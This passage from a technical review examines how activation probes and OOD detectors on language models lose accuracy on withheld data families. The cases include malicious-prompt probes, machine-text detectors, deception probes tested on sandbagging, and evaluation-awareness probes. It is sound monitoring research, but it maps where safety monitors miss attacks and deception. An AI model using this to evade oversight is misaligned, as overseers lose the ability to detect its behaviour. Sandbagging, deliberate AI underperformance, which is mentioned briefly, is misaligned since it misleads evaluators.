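As more families are added to training, the probe gives less weight to each family's own mark. The held-out score rises because those marks are only noise when the probe is tested on a new family. The seen score falls because a training family's mark is the strongest evidence for that family, and the probe now mostly ignores it. A builder who watches only the seen score would therefore conclude that the detector is getting worse.

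If a = 0, the families have no common component. The probe then consists entirely of marks that a new family lacks, so the held-out AUROC is 0.5 for any K. With b² = 16 to keep δ at 4, adding training families only does harm, because the seen AUROC falls from 0.998 with one family to 0.92 with four and 0.79 with twelve. Whether real families have a common component, and whether pooling them helps in practice, are empirical questions for later sections.

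A more flexible classifier can avoid this compromise by storing each mark separately and flagging any input that bears one of them, which keeps the seen score high as K grows. But it then needs the shared component less, so its high seen score is even weaker evidence of how well it detects new families.

### Power in one direction or coverage of all

A reference-only detector avoids choosing a direction. With reference activations distributed as N(0, I), the Mahalanobis distance defined earlier is simply the squared length of x. In d dimensions, a reference input has an average score of d with variance 2d, and an OOD input has an average of d + δ² with variance 2d + 4δ². Treating both as roughly normal gives

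AUROC ≈ Φ( δ² / √(4d + 4δ²) )

The formula doesn't depend on the direction of the shift, so the detector does equally well on every family. With δ = 4, it does only moderately well in 100 dimensions, at 0.77, and its performance falls to 0.55 in 4,096 dimensions, where the shift adds 16 to a score whose standard deviation across reference inputs is about 90.

The Mahalanobis distance therefore outperforms the Python probe only on families whose cosine with Python is low. In 100 dimensions, the cosine must be below about 0.26. In 4,096 dimensions, it must be below about 0.04, and neither detector is much use on those families.

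If a shift may point in any direction, no detector can have both the probe's power and the Mahalanobis distance's coverage. When all directions are equally likely, the likelihood ratio averaged over them depends only on the length of x and increases with it, so the Mahalanobis distance is the best detector on average. It is also equally good in every direction, so any detector that beats it in one direction must do worse in another.

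Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves a more general result. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data come from a stated distribution without specifying what else they might come from, which makes it the statistician's version of an OOD detector. Take any such test with false-positive rate α, and let recall_i be its recall on a shift of size δ along direction i. For any set of directions at right angles to each other,

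sum over i of (recall_i − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(δ²) − 1)

The right-hand side is a fixed total that has to be divided among the directions. For δ = 2 and α = 1%, it is 0.53. A probe that points in the direction of the shift catches 37% of such shifts. A test that has the same detection rate in all 4,096 directions can catch at most 2.1%, compared with 1% for flagging at random.

The budget grows very fast with δ and is about 88,000 at δ = 4. No direction can use more than 0.98 units of it, so the theorem sets no limit in 4,096 dimensions. This makes sense because a builder who knew that every shift lay along one of 4,096 axes could flag an input whenever any coordinate exceeded 4.57. This rule would catch about 29% of shifts at 1% false positives, while the Mahalanobis distance catches less than 2%. The Mahalanobis distance does poorly at δ = 4 because it also has to cover every direction between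 the axes.

Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, also shows that with this coverage, the shift needed to reach a given power grows with the fourth root of the dimension d, for tests designed to do as well as possible in their worst direction. The Mahalanobis formula gives the same rate. By that formula, an AUROC of 0.95 requires a δ of about 6.2 in 100 dimensions and 14.7 in 4,096, whereas a probe aligned with the shift needs only 2.3 in either.

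Janssen advises statisticians to find out which alternatives their tests favour and to choose a test accordingly. A builder who trains a probe on Python has made such a choice, perhaps unintentionally. Choosing well is hard with reference data alone. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on image networks by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful directions, but they needed OOD data to find them, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

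### Why training settles on the easiest separator

The pooled probe gives the shared component some weight, but neural networks often give a harder feature no weight if an easier one already separates the training classes.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on new data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with this arrangement, but it does no better than guessing once the shapes can appear in the other corners, because it had learned their locations.

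At least three rules fit the training pictures: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on data with the same arrangement can distinguish these rules. A test on a seen shift has the same limitation.

Networks can learn the easier of two features and ignore the other, even when both are equally reliable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment from 2020 by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Either half was enough to identify the class. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change the prediction. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles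 made no difference.

A detector can learn the mark of one family partly because of how training updates the weights. Under the usual logistic loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to the classifier's error on it. An undecided classifier outputs 0.5 for a Python file, so the error is 0.5. Once the brackets have raised the output to 0.999, the error is 0.001, and the file changes every weight 500 times less, including the weights for features that the network hasn't learned yet. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports this effect in networks that classify textures, which came to depend on a few coarse features even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

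Features that account for more of the variation in the data tend to be easier to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance, such as colour in images of coloured digits. In text, format and language are probably the features with the greatest variance, since they affect nearly every token.

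Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a learner will move on from a shortcut. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, with a total cost of

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of bits per example that the rule wastes through imperfect predictions. Suppose a rule based on brackets takes 100 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per example, because a few Python files have no brackets. A rule that recognises any departure from the reference data takes 2,100 bits and wastes none. The bracket rule is cheaper up to 20,000 examples, and after that the general rule takes over. But if every Python file has brackets, the bracket rule wastes nothing and stays cheaper forever. More examples can only dislodge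 a shortcut that makes mistakes on the training data, so outliers of other kinds are worth more than extra Python.

The theory also predicts that, given too much data, a learner will favour a complicated rule that exploits every cue specific to one source, even if a simpler rule would carry over better to new sources. In a detector, the complicated rule could be the flexible classifier's long list of separate marks. Marty and colleagues confirmed the predicted sequence of rules on coloured digits with artificial watermarks, a setting very different from monitoring a language model.

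A linear probe can't get permanently stuck through starvation, because its training problem has no suboptimal local minima. But training still favours the easy separator, because builders usually penalise large weights and a direction that separates the classes widely needs only a small weight.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show how this can look in a real model, though their probe detects deception rather than OOD inputs. They trained it on deceptive role-play and tested it on other kinds of deception. It scored an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They then split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and searched for the ones that carried over best. Probes restricted to about 15 of these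 components scored 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging, with weights still fitted only on role-play.

The role-play data therefore contained a signal that carried over to the new deception, but the ordinary probe failed to isolate it. Keeping only the components that probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using all of them. Yoo and Skapars's scores show what is possible, but they needed labelled examples of the new deception to choose the good components, and a builder would have no such examples for a family nobody has seen.

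Probes for malicious prompts also seem to learn surface features. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets and attributes the drop to reliance on superficial patterns.

### Real activations are not round Gaussian clouds

Someone could object that the worked example proves little, because real models' activations are not Gaussian and vary far more in some directions than in others.

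If the reference data and the families have the same covariance matrix C, the builder can remove the uneven variation by rescaling the space so that the variance is 1 in every direction. All the formulas then hold, as long as distances and cosines are measured in the rescaled space. Two families that look unrelated in the original coordinates may be close together after rescaling, or the other way round.

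The covariances can also differ. If reference inputs have covariance C_in and the test family has covariance C_out, with its centre at a displacement m from the reference centre, then a probe with weights w has

AUROC = Φ( w · m / √(wᵀ(C_in + C_out)w) )

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove this in slightly different notation in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Only the activations' projections onto the probe's direction need to be Gaussian, not the activations as a whole. Each projection adds up thousands of coordinates, which tends to make it roughly Gaussian. In the models they studied, 73% of the projections had a skewness within 0.5 of zero, the value for a Gaussian distribution.

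They also tested whether the geometry explains transfer between real tasks, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and standard language tasks. For each pair, they trained a probe on one dataset, measured its AUROC on the other, and compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the second dataset. The ordinary cosine between the two directions did not reliably predict AUROC, and in one setting it explained only 6% of the variation. A cosine that weights each direction by the variance of the test data explained at least 93% in every setting. None of the tasks was OOD detection. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labelled examples of the new task, so it can explain a failure but can't predict one on an unknown family.

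Near-zero and negative cosines also have counterparts in real models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in several domains. Each probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes from other domains scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. For another dataset, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as the lies. A probe trained on that dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance.

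A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, which is consistent with a shared component alongside family-specific directions. But training included every domain, so this result doesn't show that the probe would work on a held-out one.

Two of the worked example's figures are less reliable than the rest. Recall at 1% false positives depends on the extreme tail of the reference scores, where real data are least likely to follow a normal distribution, so recall could be far below 95% even on Python.

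The other is the 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions. In the truthfulness study, the activations had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all their variance lay in fewer than 100. Keeping only the 100 directions of greatest variance raises the figure to 0.77, provided the new family's shift lies within them. If the shift lies mainly in the discarded directions, the detector will miss it.

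## How far scores fall when a family is withheld

In the worked example, a held-out score can be anywhere from the seen score down to worse than guessing, so the size of the gap has to be measured. The image studies below test detectors whose label is "out-of-distribution". Almost all the language-model studies test classifiers with another label, such as "malicious" or "machine-written". Those classifiers are also trained on some sources and tested on others, but their scores could fall because the new source contains a harder version of what they are meant to detect.

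### Three datasets in place of two

Shafaei and colleagues made the first systematic measurement, with a protocol called OD-test. Researchers at the time usually evaluated an OOD detector with two datasets, the reference images and a single outlier set used for both fitting and testing. OD-test adds a second outlier set. The detector learns to separate reference images from one outlier set and is then tested on separating new reference images from the other.

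The experiments used seven image collections, from handwritten digits with 784 pixels to colour photographs with 27,648 values, plus two kinds of random noise as outliers. Each method ran on every compatible combination, 46 pairs for the old kind of test and 308 triplets for OD-test.

A plain binary classifier, trained to tell reference images from outliers, was almost perfect with two datasets, one of each kind. When a third dataset supplied new outliers for testing, its accuracy averaged 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. When set to accept nearly all the reference images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

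Methods with less freedom to fit the outliers lost less accuracy. The maximum-softmax detector, for example, uses them only to choose a threshold. ODIN, which also tunes two settings on them, performed best under OD-test, but even its average accuracy was below 80%. The old test therefore overstated every method's accuracy and favoured the wrong methods.

Accuracy can fall because a detector ranks new outliers too low, or because its threshold is in the wrong place even though it ranks them well. The maximum-softmax detector's score for an image doesn't depend on which outlier set the builder chose, so its drop in accuracy must come from the threshold. The binary classifier's drop could come from either cause, and its AUROC might have fallen less because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

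OD-test also found that detectors did worse on larger images. A nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by its distance from the closest training images, did well on the digits but was close to guessing on the large photographs. This fits the earlier calculation that the Mahalanobis distance loses power as dimensions are added. Variety matters too, since most of the other methods also lost accuracy when the reference photographs went from ten classes to a hundred but stayed the same size.

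### What image benchmarks have done since

These accuracies are for detectors from 2018, and benchmark designers have since adopted part of the idea. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires that the outliers used for training and tuning share no categories with the test outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues admit that the first version of OpenOOD let the training outliers overlap with the test outliers, which "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

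Test images from a new category can still come from a dataset used in tuning. When the reference set is CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, OpenOOD's tuning outliers are 20 categories from Tiny ImageNet, and other Tiny ImageNet images appear in the test. When the reference set is ImageNet, the tuning outliers come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test sets. A detector tuned this way could pick up on a collection's typical resolution or compression. Other test sets, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, come from datasets not used in tuning, so OpenOOD's average combines an easier test on familiar datasets with a harder one on new datasets. Researchers still follow this procedure, for example in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026).

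*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) argues that the usual check, which tests a detector on new images from a familiar outlier dataset, rules out only the memorisation of individual images. The paper tries a sequence of ways to combine a detector's signals into one score. Results on the usual check improve along the sequence, but results on an outlier dataset that was not used in the fitting do not. Some published improvements in OOD detection may therefore be improvements at recognising the benchmark's own outlier datasets.

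According to *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the traditional ImageNet test also has only four sources of "far" outliers, meaning images that should look very different from the reference set. One of these outlier images is a re-encoded copy of an image from ImageNet's validation set. In the same audit of seventeen image domains, the ranking of detectors changes from one domain to the next. The Mahalanobis distance has the best average across domains but fails badly on ImageNet.

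### Malicious prompts

Fomin provides the largest comparison for language models, with the label "malicious prompt". The data consist of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. For linear probes on four models, the pooled AUROCs under cross-validation and under the leave-one-dataset-out test are:

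| Model | Cross-validation | One dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

At an AUROC of 0.912, the chance that a random benign prompt outscores a random malicious one is 1 in 11, up from 1 in 250. Scores fall furthest for the two smallest models, but size alone doesn't eliminate the drop. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.910, about the same as on the 8-billion-parameter one.

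The average hides large differences between datasets. Six of them come with an official test set, which gives a seen score to compare. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the accuracies are:

| Dataset | Contents | Seen | Withheld | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
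| Qualifire | Attacks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Attacks and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so sampling noise could explain its fall of 2.5 points. The falls of 16 points or more are far too large to be noise.

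Results on a withheld dataset also depend heavily on the model. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in the output of tools that an AI agent uses. When it was withheld, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Both probes had near-perfect cross-validation scores, so those scores did not predict the difference.

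Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the threshold. Fomin flags a prompt when its score exceeds 0.5, but the best threshold for a withheld dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. The scores also rank prompts poorly on some datasets. The AUROC was 0.655 within BIPIA, a set of attacks hidden in emails, code and tables, compared with 0.994 within SafeGuard.

Detectors miss even more at strict thresholds, as in the worked example. When Fomin set the threshold to flag 0.4% of the prompts in the benign datasets, the probes caught 45.8% of harmful requests, 20.4% of jailbreaks and 11.5% of attempts to extract hidden information.

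### Datasets with only one label

In 11 of the 17 datasets in Fomin's rotation (two of the 18 are merged), every example has the same label. During cross-validation, a probe can classify these examples by recognising which dataset they come from. For example, every Mosscap prompt is malicious and comes with the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard a secret password. A probe that has learned to recognise that system prompt classifies all of Mosscap correctly, whatever the user asks. It can't learn to do this when Mosscap is withheld from training.

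*False Sense of Security*, whose probes lost between 15 and 99 points on new datasets, uses an extreme version of this arrangement. It trains each probe on one benign dataset and one malicious dataset, so anything that distinguishes the two datasets also predicts the label. Each new test set also has only one label. A probe that labels everything benign scores 0% on a malicious test set and 100% on a benign one, so a fall of 99 points is possible even if all the probe's scores have merely shifted.

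Datasets with only one label can also make the gap look too small. A probe that labels most inputs "benign" will score well on ordinary instructions whether or not it can recognise an attack. In Fomin's test, accuracy on two such datasets, Dolly and OpenOrca, was still 99.6% and 98.0% when they were withheld. Accuracy on datasets like these can hardly fall, so including them pulls the average gap towards zero.

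To check whether one-label datasets caused the gap, Fomin looked only at five datasets that contain both labels, and accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on average. The gap therefore doesn't require a one-label test set. But the probes' training data included one-label datasets, which may have taught them to rely on features that identify particular datasets.

Fomin also gives a figure of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. Accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% when it was withheld, so it can't have fallen by more than 36.9 points. Accuracy on the other five datasets fell by at most 22.2 points from their cross-validation accuracy. (The fall of 25.4 points for Jayavibhav in the table above is measured from its official test set.) The 12.5-point figure is safer to use.

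### The test repeated with 29 datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeats the leave-one-dataset-out test with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five types of probe. It is not an independent replication, because Fomin co-wrote both papers and both come from the security company Zenity. It also uses the same main Llama model and layer, and its datasets include all 18 of the original ones. But its results show more clearly where the probes fail.

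Accuracy was above 99% in cross-validation and between 77.5% and 82.1% with a dataset withheld, depending on the type of probe. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.814 and 0.918, but those figures are less comparable than the accuracies. The cross-validation AUROC pools all 29 datasets, so it mostly compares malicious prompts with benign prompts from other sources, and the source alone is often enough to identify the label. The held-out figures average the AUROCs within the seven datasets that contain both labels. Telling an attack from a benign prompt in the same dataset is probably harder, even when the probe was trained on that dataset.

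At 1% false positives, the linear probe's recall was 97.4% in cross-validation. On the seven withheld datasets it averaged 38.9%:

| Withheld dataset | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 93.5% |
| Jailbreak Classification | 82.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 44.8% |
| Deepset | 34.0% |
| Qualifire | 14.4% |
| BIPIA | 2.4% |
| AgentDojo | 0.5% |

Even these figures flatter the probe. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each withheld dataset so that exactly 1% of that dataset's benign prompts exceeded it, and an operator facing a new source would have no labelled prompts to do this with. (The AgentDojo figure means little, because only about 1% of its 5,000 prompts are benign.)

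False alarms on harmless datasets were sometimes just as bad. APIGen-MT contains ordinary conversations in which an assistant uses tools. When it was withheld from training, the linear probe flagged 99.6% of these conversations as malicious, and all five types of probe flagged at least 97.1%. The probes probably learned to treat tool use itself as a sign of an attack, because many of the tool-use conversations left in training came from attack datasets such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

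On the other hand, every type of probe was at least 99% accurate on each of two sets of Python exercises when that set was withheld. The paper's list of sources gives the same repository for both, so probes tested on one had still trained on the other. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the probes would treat unfamiliar code.

The repetition also casts some doubt on the idea that flexible detectors generalise worst. In Fomin's test, a small neural network had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe, but its average accuracy was only about one point lower. In the repetition, a small neural network had a pooled AUROC of 0.747 across the seven mixed datasets but an average of 0.844 within them. Pooling scores from separately trained networks probably explains much of that difference. A probe that learns how much attention to give each token had the highest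 average, 0.918, although it is more flexible than a linear probe. OD-test's warning about flexible methods may therefore not apply to probes.

### Machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text show a similar pattern. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on the MAGE collection. On MAGE's standard test set, the detector had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80.1% of machine-written texts at 1% false positives. When they withheld each of MAGE's ten domains in turn, the AUROC averaged 0.934 and the detection rate averaged 58.8%. The AUROC fell by only 0.048, but the share of machine-written texts that the detector missed doubled, from about 20% to 41%.

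The domain also made a large difference here. On cmv, a set of opinions from an online debating forum, the detector had an AUROC of 0.987 and a recall of 86.6%, both higher than its averages on the standard test. On XSum, a set of news articles, its AUROC was 0.825 and its recall was 27.4%.

The detector remained confident on domains it had not seen, even when it was wrong. Across the ten withheld domains, it gave 99.4% of texts a machine probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and only 69% of those confident answers were right. Most of the confident errors were human-written texts labeled as machine-written. These are the 3,019 false alarms mentioned earlier, and they make up 60% of the human-written texts. An operator who sends only uncertain cases for human review would therefore miss almost all of these mistakes.

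Withholding a generator can matter much less than withholding a domain. FAID, a collection of academic writing, has three labels for human, machine and mixed authorship. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on it and measured its accuracy on four test sets:

| What is new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the texts | 93.7% |
| The language models that wrote them | 92.7% |
| The domain (essays from an English exam) | 72.7% |
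| Both | 67.7% |

A developer who withheld only language models would conclude that the detector generalises very well.

Scores also depend on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. A detector trained on MIRAGE, which covers five domains and several kinds of rewriting, had an AUROC of 0.995 on academic peer reviews. A detector trained on peer reviews had an AUROC of 0.752 on MIRAGE and 0.533 on MAGE, which is barely better than guessing. A detector trained only on peer reviews has little chance to learn which signs of machine writing also appear in other kinds of text.

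Sometimes a detector scores higher on a new source than on the sources it was trained on. The MAGE detector averaged 0.988, with a recall of 89.6%, on HC3, a set of answers by people and by an early version of ChatGPT. HC3 may simply be easy, and a detector also trained on HC3 might score higher still, so this result doesn't mean that the seen-to-held-out gap is negative.

### Training on a single dataset

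Probes trained on one dataset tend to do worst, since nothing in their training separates the property of interest from features specific to that dataset. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tests probes that flag high-stakes conversations, where a mistake could do serious harm. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 0.996 on new examples from the training source and from 0.686 to 0.774 on a different set of conversations. The probes that read every token did better on this second set than the two that read only the last token.

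An earlier team reported about 0.96 on the same new set with a 70-billion-parameter model, and the paper suggests that the larger model may explain the difference. That is possible, but the 70-billion-parameter model in Fomin's test did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, so a larger model may not remove the gap.

Deception probes have given the worst results. In a forum post from August 2026, a researcher described training probes on one of three datasets of honest and deceptive answers and testing them on the other two, using five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset and 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset.

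That average is close to guessing, but it includes some probes that ranked the answers backwards. On all five models, probes trained on deceptive role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. The role-play data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned features of the format whose link to deception is reversed in the new data. The result needs some caution because a different, 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers. Probes on the small models were therefore tested on another model's deception, which a small model may represent differently from its own.

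### Where scores hold up

Scores fell slightly for SafeGuard, for text by new generators and for the debating forum. Two other studies also found some transfer. Both used matched negatives, which are harmless examples that share the surface features of the positive ones.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained linear probes to detect a wrong intermediate answer in a chain of arithmetic. Each problem has a correct and a corrupted version, with the same question and layout. The five types of corruption include answers that are off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. Trained on all five types, the best probes had AUROCs above 0.98. Goel and colleagues also trained on four types and tested on the fifth, for each type in turn, and concluded that the probe had not merely learned a separate surface signature for each type.

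In this experiment the probe can't succeed by identifying where a problem came from, because every source supplies equal numbers of both labels. A probe that detected only unusually large numbers should have failed on off-by-one errors. The result is therefore decent evidence of a signal that several types of error share. It doesn't show that the probe would detect an error in a legal argument or a computer program, since all the problems come from the same twelve sets of templates.

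*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) applies a similar test to 48 prompts, including matched harmless controls, on six topics that are politically sensitive for the Chinese government. The probes classified their own training prompts perfectly at every layer. When a topic was withheld, accuracy on one model was 62.5% for Tibet at some early layers and rose to 87.5% at later ones. It never exceeded 87.5% for Xinjiang. These topics have so few prompts that 87.5% probably means one mistake in eight. The experiment can therefore show that transfer happens, but it can't precisely measure how far accuracy falls.

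In most cases where scores held up, the test data had much in common with data seen in training. The arithmetic problems used the same templates, the text from new generators was still academic writing, and the debating forum came from a collection whose other nine domains were in the training data. Large falls tended to occur when a change of source altered topic, format and style together.

Scores can fall a lot even on a dataset built in a familiar way. The detector did far worse on XSum than on the debating forum, though both belong to the same collection. Having both labels in a dataset doesn't guarantee a small fall either. SafeGuard and Jayavibhav both have them, and scores fell by 1.2 points on the first and 25.4 on the second. The fall probably depends on whether the cues that separate the labels in training also separate them in the withheld data, but we can't tell that from its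 size alone.

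## Telling a surface feature from a general signal

A detector's score can fall on a withheld family because the detector had learned surface features, because the family is harder, or because the threshold is badly placed. Researchers often conclude that the first is the cause, and they may well be right, but the fall alone doesn't show it.

Some families of shifts are much harder to detect than others. *OpenOOD* (2022) sorts its test images into far sets, whose style is obviously unlike that of the reference images, and near sets, which differ only in what they show. A detector may therefore score low on a held-out family because that family would be hard to detect even if the detector had been trained on it.

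A fixed threshold can also make a detector score worse than its ranking of the prompts would allow. On the Deepset prompts, Fomin's fixed threshold of 0.5 lowers F1 by 8 points compared with the best threshold for that dataset, so some of the errors there come only from the choice of threshold. On Jayavibhav, where accuracy fell furthest, it lowers F1 by less than one point. A different threshold would hardly have helped there, so the probe probably ranks many of those prompts wrongly.

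If the seen-to-held-out gap in AUROC is still large, neither explanation can account for it. But the gap doesn't show that what the detector learned from the other families was superficial. A probe could have learned accurate information about Python that doesn't help it detect Swahili.

### Narrowness and spuriousness

A detector is narrow if it misses families of outliers it didn't train on. It is spurious if it flags normal inputs because they share a feature with the training outliers. A probe that reacts to brackets and indentation has both faults, since it misses Swahili and flags an English recipe written as a nested list. A probe that recognises valid Python syntax is just as narrow, but it raises no false alarms unless normal inputs include Python.

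The held-out test measures only narrowness. It changes the outliers and keeps drawing the normal inputs from the usual source, where the misleading feature may be rare. To find both faults in the running example, a tester needs four kinds of input:

| Test input | Correct response | Python detector | General detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, after it has become normal | Accept | Flags | Accepts |
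| Unfamiliar input that isn't Python, such as Swahili | Flag | Accepts | Flags |
| English prose about Python | Accept | Flags if it relies on vocabulary, accepts if it relies on layout | Accepts |
| Ordinary chat | Accept | Accepts | Accepts |

The usual test on a seen shift compares ordinary chat with Python that is still abnormal, and both detectors classify both correctly. Ordinary chat stays in the table because a detector that flags everything would otherwise pass on Swahili.

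When Python has become normal, the tester has to supply new reference data, because a fixed function cannot detect that the assistant has started to serve programmers. A Mahalanobis detector can recompute its mean and covariance from that data, but a probe with frozen weights can only move its threshold. In the earlier worked example, a threshold of 2.33 caught 95% of Python files and 6% of a family slightly aligned with Python. If Python now makes up a tenth of the reference data, the threshold that flags 1% of that data rises to 5.28, and recall on the slightly aligned family drops to about four in a million. Retraining the probe with Python labelled as normal would remove the false alarms, but retraining would do the same for almost any detector, so this row would no longer distinguish a surface feature from a general signal.

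Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran a real experiment with the same four-way design. Its probes are meant to detect whether a prompt is a test or comes from an ordinary user, rather than whether it is OOD. Unlike user prompts, test prompts usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova therefore had a language model rewrite user requests in benchmark format, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual-looking test prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

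| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark-format tests and casual user requests. It was narrow, because it missed every casual test, and spurious, because it flagged almost every user request in benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without the rigid format had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to layout rather than formal language. Devbunova had also matched prompt lengths across the two training sets, which rules out length as the explanation.

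Training on all four kinds repaired the probe on those kinds, but none of them was then held out. The repaired probe flagged none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also tests. It may have learned only to recognise the four collections that supplied its training examples of tests. Removing a spurious cue can therefore still leave a narrow detector.

### What a classifier's weights can show

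Fomin looks for surface features inside the detector instead. A detector can rely on these features only if the model's activations reveal which dataset a prompt comes from. The activations do reveal this, since a linear classifier identified the right dataset out of 18 for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

This classifier worked on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation vector into a very long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given prompt. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable concept, such as role-play or garbled characters. On the raw activations, accuracy was 89.1%. These figures show that information about a prompt's source is available to a detector of malicious prompts, but not that the detector uses it, since a good detector could take the same activations as input without relying on the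 source.

To see what the detector uses, Fomin compares its coefficients across the leave-one-dataset-out rotation. Let wⱼ be the coefficient of feature j when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and wⱼ₋ᵢ its coefficient when dataset i is withheld. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = min over i of ( wⱼ₋ᵢ / wⱼ )

If a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 in most rotations and 0.3 without Mosscap, its retention is 0.15. Nearly all of its apparent value came from Mosscap. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The share on Llama depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

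A simpler check would compare how often each feature is active on malicious and benign prompts. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts would have passed that check because they were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts. Datasets with only one label produced most of the shortcuts, and Mosscap alone accounted for six.

A feature can have low retention without being superficial. One that recognised attempts to extract a password, for example, would lose most of its coefficient when Mosscap was withheld, because few other prompts would activate it. Low retention therefore doesn't distinguish features that identify a dataset from features that identify a kind of attack found mostly in one dataset.

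If the shortcuts caused the poor held-out scores, removing them should improve those scores. Fomin removed all 14, and the average AUROC on withheld datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. On Gemma, removing the 22 shortcuts raised accuracy by 0.7 points, far less than the gap. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

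This result is evidence against the idea that a few bad features spoil an otherwise general detector. It is weaker evidence against the detector relying on shortcuts at all. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and many others may carry the same information about the source, which is how Fomin explains the result. Running the dataset classifier again without the 14 features would test this explanation. If the classifier still identified the source almost every time, then removing those features took away very little of that information.

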